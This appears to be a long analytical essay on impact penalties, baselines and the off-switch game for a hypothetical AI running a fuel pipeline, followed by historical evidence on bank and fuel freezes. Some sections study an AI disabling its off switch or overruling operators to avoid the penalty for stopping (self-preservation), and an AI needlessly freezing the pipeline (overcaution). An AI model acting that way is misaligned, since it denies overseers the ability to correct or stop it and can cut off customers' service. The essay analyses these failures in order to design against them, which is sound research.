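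The AI might keep pumping despite the penalty if its task reward is large enough. Suppose it earns 1 point for each unit delivered, and the penalty has a weight of β. With stepwise inaction, continuing is worth 100 − 100β and stopping is worth 0, so the AI shuts the pipeline whenever β is above 1. With the never-deployed baseline, continuing is worth 100 − 10β and handing over is worth 90, so above the same threshold the AI makes an orderly handover to the operators instead of shutting the pipeline.

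The way designers usually choose the weight makes this worse. They often start with a heavy penalty, under which the agent does nothing, and reduce it until the agent does its task. Naiff and Goel call this safe in principle, though they doubt that it always finds a good setting. The early trials are harmless for a robot in a room with a vase, but on a live pipeline the first trial would cut off every customer.

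People can make the same mistake without a formula. When they tell an agent "if in doubt, do nothing," they assume that nobody is relying on its next action.

The starting-state and never-deployed baselines discourage the freeze in this example, but partly by luck. If the AI took over during an outage, the starting-state baseline flow is 0 and the penalties are the same as for stepwise inaction. If customers need only 60 units a day in summer, the AI loses 40 points for reducing the flow to match.

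The never-deployed baseline depends on who would do the work if the AI didn't. Lindner and colleagues note that Armstrong and Levinstein used a world without the AI, while later researchers used one in which the AI is present but never acts. In the pipeline example, the operators have gone home because the AI is in charge, so a world with an idle AI delivers 0 units rather than 90.

Even with the operators included, this baseline penalises an AI for being useful. If the AI raised the flow to 200, continuing would differ from the baseline by 110 and stopping by 90, so an AI that couldn't hand over would have less impact, by this measure, if it froze the pipeline. The baseline also doesn't account for what people have done because the AI was there. Naiff and Goel warn that reversing old changes can do severe harm, since others may have made decisions based on them. A hospital that got rid of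 its spare tank after years of reliable deliveries might suffer badly from a drop to 90 units, which this baseline counts as no impact.

### A safe handover as the baseline

Lindner and colleagues suggest replacing inaction as the baseline with a policy that experts know to be safe. For the pipeline, this could be a handover to the operators, who would serve as the backup in a fail-operational design. If the operators would deliver 90 units, the penalties are 10 for continuing, 0 for handing over and 90 for stopping. These match the never-deployed figures, but they depend on what the operators can do today rather than on an imagined history.

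The designer therefore has to know how good today's operators are. If they are out of practice and would manage only 40 units, handing over still incurs no penalty, because it matches the baseline by definition, even though customers lose 60 units a day. Stopping at once now incurs a penalty of 40, compared with 60 for continuing, so a neglected backup makes the freeze score better than normal service.

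Lindner and colleagues concede that writing a safe policy can take a long time and isn't always feasible. They call safe baselines for continuous control an open problem that designers must solve before using impact penalties on such tasks.

A handover also takes several steps, such as calling in a crew, lowering the pressure and transferring the controls. Lindner and colleagues object that agents like those of Turner and colleagues, which forecast one action followed by inaction, could consider a first step but couldn't plan the steps that must follow it. On the pipeline, the forecast would show the fuel stopping halfway through the handover. Lindner and colleagues would prefer a forecast in which the agent continues with its actual plan.

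An AI that earns points only for fuel has little reason to maintain the equipment needed for a handover. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes a simulated agent that made cars until someone pressed a button, after which it had to switch to another task. A fault was going to disable the equipment for the second task, and the agent let it happen because preventing it would have meant making one fewer car. A version with an extra reward term for keeping that equipment working prevented the fault.

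### Penalising only harm

A designer could also stop charging the AI for doing better than the baseline. The penalty becomes

max(baseline flow − actual flow, 0)

If the baseline is a handover that delivers 90 units, the penalty is 0 for continuing or handing over and 90 for stopping. If the operators would deliver only 40, the penalty is 40 for stopping and still 0 for continuing, so the freeze no longer scores better than normal service. But this repair doesn't help under stepwise inaction, where the baseline flow is 0. No flow can be lower than that, so the penalty is 0 for all three choices and doesn't discourage the freeze.

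Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, also use a world without the AI as the line between benefit and harm. They then grade the harm with a number η between 0 and 1. An AI's performance V is η-catastrophic if

V ≤ η × V⊥ + (1 − η) × V∅

V∅ is the value people would get with no AI, and V⊥ is the value of a world that bears no relation to what people want, such as a random arrangement of its parts. If we measure the pipeline's value by its daily flow, V∅ is 90 and V⊥ might be 0. A flow of 45 is then 0.5-catastrophic, and a complete stop is at the worst end of the scale. Marklund and colleagues intend this measure for judging a design in advance, not as a penalty for training an agent, but it ranks the three choices sensibly.

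A designer who wants to penalise only harm has to define harm, and much of the appeal of an impact penalty was that it avoided this. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and loses points for the mass of waste it releases. It may prefer a process that releases a little toxic waste to one that releases a lot of harmless oxygen. Fuel flow is a crude measure too. If the pipeline is leaking into a river, pumping more fuel does more damage, yet the penalty still counts a stop as a loss of 90.

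### Asking a person

Lindner and colleagues also suggest using a high penalty as a signal to ask the designer for feedback, instead of subtracting it from the reward. The baseline still determines what the AI asks about. Suppose it must ask before any action with a penalty above 50. With the never-deployed baseline, it asks before stopping the pipeline. With stepwise inaction, it asks before continuing or handing over, but can stop without asking.

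The AI also needs a default for what to do while it waits for an answer. If it does nothing, the fuel stops before anyone replies. If it keeps pumping, the designer has already decided that pumping is the safe default, which the baseline was supposed to determine. Whoever answers, perhaps in the middle of the night, also needs to know how a stop would affect customers they have never dealt with.

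### Why a low-impact AI might resist shutdown

An AI that tries hard to avoid a freeze may also try to avoid its own shutdown. The pipeline's operators might discover an intruder altering the AI's instructions and try to switch it off. Shutting down would have an impact of 100 measured against the starting state, or 90 measured against the world where the AI was never deployed. Disabling the off switch and continuing to pump would have an impact of 0 or 10, respectively. The more heavily a designer penalises the loss of fuel, the stronger the AI's reason to disable the switch.

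In Turner and colleagues' off-switch test, agents disabled the switch if their penalty used the starting state as the baseline or counted only losses. The agent whose penalty used stepwise inaction as the baseline and counted both gains and losses left the switch alone, because doing nothing led to shutdown and avoiding shutdown therefore counted as a change. Doing nothing on the pipeline leads to a freeze, so the same penalty would count avoiding the freeze as a change and make the agent let the fuel stop flowing.

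The task reward can also give an agent a reason to prevent its own shutdown. Lindner and colleagues discuss a proposal to reward an agent for as long as its task stays done, which would remove its reason to put the vase back on the belt. They point out that such an agent can keep collecting rewards by preventing its shutdown. An AI that earns points for each day's fuel has the same incentive.

### The off-switch game with a cost of stopping

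*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when an AI would choose to leave its off switch alone. In the game, a robot wants to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It can act without asking, which may mean disabling the switch, or it can propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. It can also switch itself off. The action is worth U to the human, and switching off is worth 0.

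If the human allows the action only when U is positive, the value of waiting is the average of max(U, 0), which is never less than the value of acting without asking or of switching off. The robot gains from waiting because the human's decision shows whether the action is good.

On the pipeline, suppose the AI thinks there is an 80% chance that continuing is worth 10 and a 20% chance that it is worth −30 because of a fault the AI can't see. Continuing without asking is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average, since the operator will stop the AI if there is a fault. Because waiting is worth more, the AI leaves the switch alone.

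Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set the value of switching off at 0 for convenience, but a stop that cuts off customers harms them. If that harm is 20, the operator still prefers stopping to continuing with a fault, because −20 is better than −30. Waiting for the operator's decision is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the harm is 40, an operator who considers the customers will let the AI continue even with the fault, because −30 is better than −40, but one who forgets them will still switch it off.

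| Cost of stopping | Continue without asking | Wait, operator counts the cost | Wait, operator ignores the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 20 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 40 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The AI never does worse by waiting for an operator who considers the penalty for stopping, though it gains less from waiting as the penalty rises. If the operator ignores the penalty, the AI does better by disabling the off switch once the penalty exceeds 30.

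Mistakes also matter more when stopping does a lot of harm. Suppose the AI is certain that continuing is worth 10, and the operator presses the switch by mistake one time in ten. Waiting for the operator's decision is then worth 9 if stopping does no harm and 7 if the harm is 20. In both cases the AI prefers to continue without asking. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, when the human is not fully rational, an AI will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. But designers shouldn't simply make it as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an AI that is less confident than its evidence warrants is easier to correct but less useful.

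### Who should weigh the cost

These figures support letting the operator judge the harm of stopping. An AI that relies on its own estimate may wrongly disable the switch. If the true harm is 20, but the AI puts it at 40 and thinks the operator has overlooked it, the AI values waiting at 0 and disabling the switch at 2, so it disables the switch, although waiting was really worth 4. Its estimate may come from the same faulty software, or the same intruder, that made the operator want to stop it. Stopping also does the most harm in the systems that most people depend on, so the AIs running those systems would have the strongest reason to resist. If the AI instead trusts the operator to have weighed the harm, it can treat the operator's pressing the switch as evidence that stopping is better, even after counting the harm to customers.

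*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) builds this priority into the agent's reward. The reward has five separate terms. From heaviest to lightest, they cover deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that the lower terms can't override deference. For example, if the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, an agent that waits for the human (+1 on deference) instead of acting without asking (−1) gains 14 points. Truthfulness can change the total by at most 8, impact by 3 and the task, scored between −1 and 1, by 2. Together these come to 13, which is less than the gain from waiting.

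An agent that switches itself off also scores −1 on deference. Nayebi's design would therefore keep the AI from freezing the pipeline on its own initiative, even if freezing it scored better on the impact term.

Nayebi also proves that people benefit on average from such an agent, provided that the human switches it off whenever that looks better and that an immediate shutdown is not harmful on average. The second assumption fails for a pipeline that people depend on. The agent would still obey, but the proof no longer guarantees that people come out ahead. Nayebi shows separately that an agent can accept correction without doing good, or the reverse.

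The main objection to letting the operator weigh the harm of stopping the system is that people can judge it badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be irresponsible to show a big red off switch to a toddler riding alone to preschool in a driverless car. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites work by Milli and others on people who are not perfectly rational. An AI that acts on a good model of what such people want can serve them better than one that follows their literal instructions.

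*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes explicit that the game assumes operators know what continuing is worth. Pipeline operators understand much more than a toddler does, but much of the harm from a stop falls on people they have never met. An AI that tracks every customer's stock may well know more about that harm than they do.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a finding by Garber and others that such private knowledge can lead even an AI with the right goals to resist shutdown. If the AI knows that a hospital has six hours of diesel left and the operator doesn't, it may expect the operator to stop it wrongly. Telling the operator could help, but Nayebi notes another of Garber's results, that giving the human more information can sometimes make the AI less willing to wait, because the human also learns something from the AI's decision to wait. Nayebi's agent avoids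 this problem because its deference doesn't depend on such calculations.

The reply is a good reason for the AI to share what it knows, but a much weaker reason to let it overrule the operator. An operator who hears about the hospital can send a tanker there and then stop the pipeline. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) lists conditions from Carey and Everitt that give the AI and the operator roughly these roles: the AI shuts down on request, keeps people informed enough to know when to request it, and ensures that shutting down does no harm. On a pipeline, the AI could do most of this before any emergency by keeping the handover ready and warning the operators when customers' stocks are low.

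A designer could also exempt shutdowns that a person orders from the impact penalty, but still penalise any freeze the AI starts itself. With the never-deployed baseline, continuing would still carry a penalty of 10 and an ordered shutdown would carry none, so the AI would have a small incentive to provoke the order. Penalising only harm removes that incentive, because continuing then carries no penalty either. The AI would still lose its task reward when it shut down, so deference would have to rank above the task, as it does in Nayebi's design. Nobody appears to have tested this combination on a system that people depend on.

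The right response to a shutdown order may also depend on the situation. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) therefore defines the designer's task as building an agent that obeys shutdown requests in specified circumstances. The pipeline's operators could agree on two orders in advance, one for a handover and one for an immediate stop. A handover would cost customers 10 units a day instead of 100. But it relies on the AI's cooperation, so it is the wrong order if the operators suspect the AI or think an intruder controls it. For that case, they need a way to take over the pumps without going through the AI.

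## What financial freezes have cost

The losses in the pipeline example were invented. Operators deciding whether to stop a real system need real ones, and people disagree about when to stop partly because they make different guesses about four quantities:

- how fast harm grows as a freeze goes on
- how much of the harm comes from the public's reaction, such as a run, and not from the stop itself
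- how fully people recover once service returns
- how much harm the stop prevented

People who think that a short stop does little damage and that those affected recover fully will want to stop the system first, while people who expect a run within hours will want to keep it going. Graduated stops make most sense if harm grows slowly enough to leave time for the gentler steps. The designer of an impact penalty therefore has to estimate how much damage a short stop does, how fully people recover, how soon a run would start, and how fast harm grows.

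Financial freezes are a good place to look for the answers, since banks keep detailed records and several of the freezes were deliberate.

| Freeze | What stopped | For how long | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, 2016 | Most banknotes | Several months | To expose hidden cash |
| United States, 1933 | All banks | A week, longer for weak banks | To end a run |
| Ireland, 1966 | Nearly all bank branches | Three months | Industrial dispute |
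| Ireland, 1970 | The main banks | Six and a half months | Industrial dispute |
| Ireland, 1976 | The main banks | About three months | Industrial dispute |
| Greece, 2015 | All banks | Three weeks, with some limits for four years | To end a run |

### India's banknotes

At 8:15 p.m. on 8 November 2016, India's prime minister announced on television that the 500- and 1,000-rupee notes, worth about $7.50 and $15, would stop being legal tender at midnight. They made up 86% of the country's cash by value. People could deposit the old notes in a bank until the end of December, but with a few exceptions they could not spend them. The government wanted to expose untaxed and criminal money, so it kept the plan secret and printed few replacement notes in advance, and it took months to print enough.

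In India, the rest of the financial system kept working. People could still pay by cheque or card, and interest rates hardly moved. India is therefore a fairly clean test of what happens when one means of payment freezes without a banking crisis.

India's official growth figures barely show the effect of the cash shortage. Chodorow-Reich, Gopinath and colleagues explain in *Cash and the Economy* that statisticians estimate the quarterly output of small unregistered businesses mostly from data on registered ones. Unregistered businesses provide about four-fifths of India's jobs and rely heavily on cash, so the figures miss many of the people the shortage was most likely to hurt. Other events that year, such as a rise in oil prices, also affected the national totals.

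Chodorow-Reich and colleagues compared districts with one another. New notes reached local banks through about 4,000 storage sites called currency chests, whose daily records show how much cash each district received. In December 2016, the median district had 42% of its former cash, while the best-supplied tenth of districts had at least 70%. If districts that received fewer notes also lost more jobs, and nothing else explains the difference, the shortage probably caused the losses.

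This comparison would be misleading if the central bank had sent more notes to places that were already doing well. It probably couldn't have done so at first, because few officials knew of the plan in advance and the bank didn't know where the old notes were. It began adjusting deliveries to local demand only in early 2017. Before November, the districts that would later run short had shown much the same trends as the others.

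No official monthly figures existed for each district's economy, so the researchers instead used a private survey that asks about 110,000 adults a month whether they are working, and satellite measurements of light at night, which dims when shops close early or factories drop an evening shift. Between districts near the two ends of the range for cash, employment growth differed by about 4% and night light by about 14%. Earlier research suggests that output changes by roughly 0.3% for each 1% change in light, so the difference in light also implies an output gap of about 4%. This agreement is good evidence because a household survey and a satellite are unlikely to share the same errors.

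Scaling these gaps up to the whole country gives a loss of 3.3% of employment and 3.6% of output. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues conclude that the shortage reduced economic activity by at least 3 percentage points in November and December. October was normal, so the loss over the whole quarter was two-thirds as large, or at least 2 points.

They call this a lower bound because districts trade with one another. Suppose one district runs short of cash and its neighbour doesn't. Output in the first falls by 6%, and because it buys less from the neighbour, output there falls by 2%. A researcher who sees only the 4-point gap will put the losses at 4% and zero, when they were 6% and 2%. Second-order harm that crosses district borders therefore makes the estimate too low.

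The bound applies only to the shortage of notes. The central bank issued 21 press releases changing the rules in November alone, which caused confusion in every district. A comparison between districts can't measure an effect that is the same everywhere, whether that is a loss of confidence in the government or a gain. It also can't separate the effect of the missing notes from the effect of the public's reaction to them. A family that stopped spending its remaining 100-rupee notes in case things got worse would add to the measured loss.

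Output fell only about a tenth as much as cash did, largely because people found substitutes. Between October and December, card payments in shops rose sixfold and electronic wallet payments doubled. Both grew most where cash was scarcest. Shopkeepers may also have given informal credit or quietly accepted old notes.

The harm was greatest at the start and faded in the spring of 2017 as new notes arrived. By June, the median district had as much cash as before the shortage. We can't tell from this how harm grows the longer a shortage lasts, because this one kept easing. A shortage that stayed at its December level might have become easier to bear as more people signed up for electronic wallets, or much harder as small traders used up their savings.

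The recovery did not make up for what people had lost. A labourer who found no work for six weeks in the winter might have had a job again by April, but would not have recovered the missing wages. Bank lending also fell at least 2% below its expected path, and that effect may have lasted longer.

Early signs suggested that the freeze had prevented little harm. Holders returned 99% of the old notes, though some people had expected those with illegal cash to abandon it rather than explain it to a bank. Better tax collection may still have brought long-term gains, which Chodorow-Reich and colleagues did not try to measure. The economist Kenneth Rogoff, who favours phasing out most cash, had advised doing it slowly and with plenty of notice. Notice would have spared ordinary people most of the harm, but it would also have given anyone with hidden cash time to convert it. Operators face the same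 trade-off when warning users of a freeze would also warn an intruder.

### America's banks in 1933

On 14 February 1933, the governor of Michigan closed every bank in the state to prevent the failure of one in Detroit. *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?* (Silber, 2009) describes how this backfired when depositors in other states took it as confirmation that banks were unsafe and rushed to withdraw their money. The governors of Ohio and Indiana publicly denied planning closures, but the governor of Maryland closed the banks there on 25 February. By 4 March, every state had closed or restricted at least some of its banks.

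In the four weeks to 8 March, the cash held by the public rose by $1.78 billion, or about a third, with almost all of the increase coming after the Michigan closure. Historians still disagree about the causes of the panic, which also include the fear that the dollar would lose its link to gold, so the closure didn't cause the whole increase. But Michigan's governor had closed the state's banks to contain a problem at one bank, and the public's reaction probably did far more harm than that bank's failure would have.

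Franklin Roosevelt became president on 4 March 1933 and closed every bank in the country from Monday 6 March. He had planned to reopen them after four days but extended the closure to a week. Americans could not withdraw, deposit or transfer money. Jabaily's *Bank Holiday of 1933* reports surprisingly little panic. The most common difficulty was cashing pay cheques. Shops gave more credit, railway companies promised not to strand travellers, and a church in Texas accepted IOUs. In a Bronx traffic court, 28 people served a day in jail rather than pay fines of $2 to $5 in cash.

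Banks began to reopen on 13 March, and people queued to put their money back. By the end of the month they had returned two-thirds of the $1.78 billion they had withdrawn.

Silber attributes this success to a guarantee. Until then, the Federal Reserve had to hold gold worth 40% of the notes it issued, and by 3 March its New York branch held only 24%. The Emergency Banking Act, which Congress passed on 9 March, let the Federal Reserve issue emergency notes backed by a bank's assets instead of gold. A regional Reserve Bank might still have rejected a struggling bank's assets as too risky, so Roosevelt promised to ask Congress to cover any losses. The Federal Reserve could then supply a reopened bank with as much cash as its depositors demanded.

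Newspapers reported that the government was in effect guaranteeing deposits, and on 12 March Roosevelt told the country by radio that money was safer in a reopened bank than under a mattress. Few depositors then asked for their money, and the banks needed little of the emergency currency. Like the Treasury's guarantee of money-market funds in 2008, the promise seems to have worked largely because people believed it.

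The economists Peter Temin and Barrie Wigmore doubt that the closure mattered much. They think the economy turned round when Roosevelt let the dollar fall in value later that spring. Wigmore adds that officials could not have examined thousands of banks properly in a week. Silber replies that share prices rose by 15% on 15 March, the first day of trading after the closure, but that rise is only just statistically significant once he allows for the days the market was shut. The return of the cash is better evidence because it happened in March, before the policies that Temin and Wigmore credit. The reopening therefore probably ended the run, whatever caused the wider recovery.

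Roosevelt also told listeners that a bank opening later in the week was just as sound as one opening on the first day, but depositors evidently didn't believe him. Jaremski, Richardson and Vossmeyer (2023), in *Signals and Stigmas from Banking Interventions*, tracked almost every commercial bank in the country. Of the 16,790 in business when the closure began, 11,793 had fully reopened by the end of March. By July, these had 15% more assets than comparable banks that reopened between April and June. Even the banks with the strongest published accounts among those that reopened late had attracted fewer deposits than the banks with the weakest accounts among those that reopened early.

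For nationally chartered banks, the gap lasted at least until 1940. Counties where more banks had reopened early still had more deposits in 1954.

Some of the banks that reopened late may have deserved their reputation, because regulators knew things that were not in the published accounts. One large New York bank looked healthy on paper but stayed shut, and a court convicted its president of fraud the following year. But regulators also worked hastily from old examination records, and a statistical model that uses the banks' accounts, location and local politics explains only about 77% of their decisions. Jesse Jones, who ran the government's emergency lending agency, admitted that many unsound banks had reopened. A sound bank that reopened a few weeks late because of a hasty decision could therefore suffer for years.

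Jaremski and colleagues think this weakens Silber's explanation, because if people had trusted the guarantee, deposits should soon have evened out between early- and late-reopening banks. The point is fair but not decisive, since people who have moved their savings to a bank that serves them well have little reason to move them back. The guarantee was also informal, and the official deposit insurance that began in 1934 covered only the first $2,500 in each account. The order of reopening and the guarantee may both have calmed depositors.

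The stigma did little damage outside banking. Retail sales, wholesale trade and manufacturing recovered as fast in counties with more banks that reopened late as they did elsewhere. Jaremski and colleagues suggest that government agencies replaced the missing credit by lending to businesses directly or sharing the risk with local banks. A freeze can therefore do lasting harm to the institutions it stops without doing the same to the wider economy, at least when someone provides a substitute.

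This evidence can't isolate the harm done by the week of closure itself. Comparing counties reveals the effect of reopening late, but every county lost its banks on 6 March, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. The Depression was also at its lowest point, and the run had drained the banks before Roosevelt closed them.

About 4,000 banks never reopened, probably mostly because of the crisis rather than the freeze, since regulators kept them shut in the belief that they were insolvent. The freeze did lock their customers out in the meantime. On 12 April, 4,215 banks holding nearly $4 billion of deposits were still closed. Some states eased this by letting banks partially reopen. Massachusetts, for example, at first let customers of restricted banks withdraw up to $10 for food, fuel and medicine.

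### Ireland without banks

Ireland's bank closures come closer to isolating the harm of a freeze. The main banks were sound, but shut in 1966, 1970 and 1976 because of disputes with their staff. The effects of the closures therefore can't be confused with those of a financial crisis, and the closures didn't avert any danger.

People kept paying by cheque while the banks were closed. Shopkeepers held the cheques until the banks reopened, in effect giving customers a loan of unknown length. Shops and pubs also took in more cash than they needed and were nervous about storing it, so they exchanged it for cheques from employers who had wages to pay. In 1970, a publican near Dublin told a reporter that he held thousands of pounds in cheques and wasn't worried, because he dealt only with regulars.

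Horgan, Kenny and Lennard (2026), in *Banks and the Economy*, argue that the story is too optimistic, though it is often cited as an example of an economy managing without banks. They studied the 1966 closure, which shut 829 of the country's 836 commercial bank branches from 5 May to 5 August. National income grew by 0.8% that year, after average growth of 4% a year since 1961. This was about 3 percentage points below the forecasts of 3.5% and 3.8% made before the closure.

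That probably overstates the bank closure's effect. The government's forecast assumed no widespread industrial unrest, but Ireland lost more working days to strikes in 1966 than in any year since 1937. The bank dispute accounted for less than half of them. A British seamen's strike also disrupted shipping for 47 days, though Irish exports beat the forecasts.

The timing is also a problem. A loss of 3% of a year's output equals 12% of three months' output, and nothing suggests that the economy shrank that much while the banks were closed. Quarterly output fell by 0.7% in the spring and then rebounded. Either much of the loss came after the banks reopened, or much of the shortfall had other causes.

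Horgan and colleagues find some evidence of a lasting loss. By one statistical measure, output fell from slightly above its trend to 3.2% below it in the second quarter, and stayed on a lower path for a year and a half after the banks reopened. The banks had become more cautious, keeping more cash and lending a smaller share of their assets. But shoppers soon made the large purchases they had put off, which suggests a quick recovery.

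*Banks and the Economy* (Lennard, Kenny and Horgan, 2023), an earlier version of the same paper, estimated that economic activity was 6% lower than it would otherwise have been. The 2026 version drops that figure and uses the comparison with forecasts instead. The closure probably did real damage, but the size of that damage is very uncertain because the estimate depends so much on the method.

The monthly figures are more useful for seeing how harm changes with the length of a freeze. In 1966, electricity production fell by 8.6% in May, the first month of the closure, and retail sales were lowest in June. Sales had recovered by July, although the banks were still closed. People seem to have needed a few weeks to work out who would cash a cheque and who had spare coins.

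Here the buffer was partly trust, and unlike a buffer that protects people until it runs out, it took time to organise. It was also weakening by June. Companies were hoarding notes in case the closure dragged on, and one Dublin department store had limited credit to its best customers. Some livestock fairs made no sales because buyers couldn't get cash, which hurt even farmers who had no quarrel with a bank and no cheques to clear.

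The 1970 closure tested this buffer for longer. *The cheque republic* (Norman and Zimmerman, 2016) reports that people wrote about ten million cheques, worth more than £3 billion, that no bank could clear. The banks reopened in mid-November, but staff did not finish working through the backlog until early 1971.

Krueger (2018) notes in *Money and Credit* that the employers' federation heard of no firm that had to stop production during the bank closure. He gives several reasons that would not apply to every freeze. The public had expected the closure and withdrawn extra cash. Some smaller banks and the Post Office stayed open, and about 40% of the businesses in one survey had opened accounts elsewhere. British banknotes were worth the same as Irish ones, and the amount in circulation rose from £5 million to about £40 million.

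The harm fell on people who were less able to adapt. Norman and Zimmerman quote a builder who employed 10 people and said he would have hired 30 if the banks had been open. He spent three days a week looking for cash to pay wages. The register of owners for certain British government bonds was locked inside an Irish bank, so the British Treasury couldn't pay them their interest. One owner wrote that he faced a court summons because he had been relying on the interest to pay his local taxes.

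Krueger argues that the arrangement could not have lasted much longer, because every uncleared cheque added to the risk that somebody would be unable to pay. A business can meet its obligations when the banks reopen only if

(1 − f) × R + D + C + O ≥ W

R is the value of the cheques it has received, f is the share of those cheques that turn out to be worthless, and W is the value of the cheques it has written. D is the money it had in the bank when the closure began, C is its cash, and O is the overdraft the bank will allow.

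For example, a shop with £200 in the bank and no other cash or overdraft receives £1,000 in cheques each month and writes £1,000 to its suppliers. If 4% of the cheques it receives are worthless, it loses £40 a month, so it can pay everyone in full if the banks reopen within five months. After six months, it has £5,960 to cover £6,000 of its own cheques, so one of its suppliers goes short and may then fail to pay somebody else.

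This kind of harm is hard to see coming because nothing looks wrong during the first five months. By the end of the 1970 bank closure, about 60% of retailers in a central bank survey either were unsure to what extent they would have kept accepting cheques or would have accepted them only for a limited time. Many would have refused cheques from the start if they had known that the banks would be shut for six months. A freeze can apparently do harm early, while people are still adjusting, and again much later, when the risks they have taken on lead to losses.

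Enough cheques bounced in 1970 that people remembered it in the next dispute. During the 1976 bank closure, one publican put up a banner reading, "When the banks start serving booze, we will start cashing cheques". There seems to be no good estimate of what that closure cost, but the banner suggests that each freeze left people less trusting when the next one came.

### Greece's capital controls

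Greece closed its banks on 29 June 2015, after depositors had spent months withdrawing money for fear that the country would leave the euro. The European Central Bank had just refused to increase its emergency lending to Greek banks. For three weeks, people could withdraw no more than €60 a day from cash machines. They could still pay by card within the country, but needed approval to send money abroad. The government opened some branches for pensioners who had no bank cards.

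Norman and Zimmerman point out that Ireland's experience is a poor guide to Greece's. Irish shopkeepers accepted cheques because they expected the banks to reopen and honour them. In Greece, people doubted that the banks were solvent, so a cheque would have been worth little even from a trusted customer. Cards partly filled the role that cheques had played in Ireland, but they depended on the closed banks continuing to process payments.

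The public reacted mainly before the freeze, and the freeze contained that reaction. Lifting the freeze took much longer than imposing it. The banks reopened on 20 July, but the government eased the limits on cash and foreign transfers gradually and removed the last of them in September 2019. Lifting limits too early may restart a run, so the timing depended on how long depositors took to regain confidence.

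How much harm the closure prevented depends on what the alternative was. If the banks had kept paying out with no new money from the European Central Bank, they would soon have run out of cash, and the closure prevented that disorderly collapse. The closure may have been unnecessary if the alternative was for the central bank to lend freely, as Bagehot advised. But Bagehot would have lent only to sound banks, and people disagreed about whether Greece's banks were sound.

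The cost of closing Greece's banks is equally hard to isolate. In May 2015, the European Commission expected the Greek economy to grow by 0.5% that year. In August, after the closure, it expected a fall of 2.3%. Output fell by less than 0.5%, helped by a good tourist season. The gap between the May forecast and the outcome is less than 1 percentage point, but it includes the effects of a missed payment to the International Monetary Fund, a referendum on the terms of a rescue and months of uncertainty about the currency. All of these affected the whole country within a few weeks of the closure, so researchers can't compare districts where banks closed with districts where they stayed open.

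## What fuel freezes have cost

During Ireland's bank closures, people got by on cheques and trust. Fuel has no such substitute, because lorries stop when their tanks are empty. People have to rely on existing stocks, so the harm from a fuel freeze depends heavily on how long those stocks last.

Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the American East Coast, closed its line for six days in 2021 as a precaution. Protesters blocked Britain's refineries and fuel depots for about a week in 2000. The war that began in the Middle East on 28 February 2026 closed the Strait of Hormuz, and shipping there was still far from normal nine months later. Colonial is the only one of these cases in which an operator chose to stop its own working system, so the other two mainly show how far the harm can spread.

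### Colonial's decision to stop

Colonial normally moves about 100 million gallons of petrol, diesel and jet fuel a day from Gulf Coast refineries to customers as far away as New York Harbor. In *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (2021), its chief executive gave the US Senate a timeline of the shutdown.

Just before 5 a.m. on Friday 7 May, an employee found a ransom note on a computer in the company's office network. The employee told the operations supervisor in the control centre, who ordered a shutdown. Staff began closing the line at about 5:55 and confirmed by 6:10 that all 5,500 miles had shut, which cut off about 260 delivery points.

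Everyone at Colonial, from the chief executive to the operators in the field, has stop-work authority. In the hearing record, Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022), Blount told senators that staff train to respond to any threat, and gave the example of an extension cord that someone might trip over. The same authority covers stopping a job to tape down a cord, which causes little disruption, and shutting down a pipeline that supplies fuel for more than 50 million people.

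The computers that run Colonial's pumps and valves are on a different network from its office computers. The intruders had encrypted files on the office network, and nobody knew where they had got in or how far they had gone. If they reached the control network, they might be able to change the pipeline's pressure or flow. Staff couldn't rule out a physical attack either, so they drove more than 29,000 miles inspecting the line.

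Blount told the committee that even a 1% chance of a compromised control network made the shutdown worthwhile. At that probability, shutting down reduces expected harm only if a compromise would have done more than 100 times as much harm as closing the pipeline. He gave no estimate of either. When Senator Maggie Hassan asked whether the company's cost-benefit analyses had considered what a cyberattack would do to consumers or the economy, he answered, "I would not say that we approached it that way." But he said his concern on the first day was for ambulances and other emergency services. During the shutdown, CNN reported a financial motive: the attack had hit the billing system, and the company feared it couldn't charge customers correctly.

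### Six days to reopen

The company paid the attackers $4.4 million on 8 May for a tool to unlock its files, but the tool worked imperfectly. Staff still had to search their systems for malware and repair the ones they needed to run the pipeline. They kept the pipeline under pressure and read the gauges by hand so they could restart it sooner. It began to reopen on the evening of 12 May.

Colonial ran small sections of the pipeline manually in the meantime. It considered doing this along the whole line, but its operations team thought repairing the computers would be quicker. Blount said many of the people who used to run the pipeline by hand were retiring or had already gone. Colonial's manual backup had weakened in much the way critics of graduated stops fear. The company also had little practice at reopening the whole system, which had closed completely only once before, for a couple of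 hours at the turn of the millennium.

Fuel was moving at normal rates by 17 May, according to OPIS's *Colonial Pipeline Shutdown Analysis*, but the company warned that terminals, wholesalers and filling stations would need longer. For drivers, the restart therefore probably took about as long as the shutdown.

Nobody knows how much harm the stop prevented. A month later, Mandiant, the security firm investigating the attack, had not confirmed any evidence of intruders in the control network, and DarkSide, the gang responsible, didn't usually attack such systems. The shutdown may therefore have been a false alarm. But Blount credited the response with stopping the malware from spreading.

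If the office and pump networks had been better separated, the supervisor might have been able to keep the fuel moving, because staff could have been confident of cutting every link between the two. Colonial hired specialists after the attack to improve that separation.

### What a price rise of 4 cents leaves out

American petrol prices reached a seven-year high that May. Many news reports blamed the shutdown, but the economic recovery from the pandemic was also raising demand everywhere. The University of Kansas' *Cyberattack on Colonial Pipeline affected gas prices far less than initially reported* describes how Tsvetan Tsvetanov and Srishti Slaria tried to separate the two causes.

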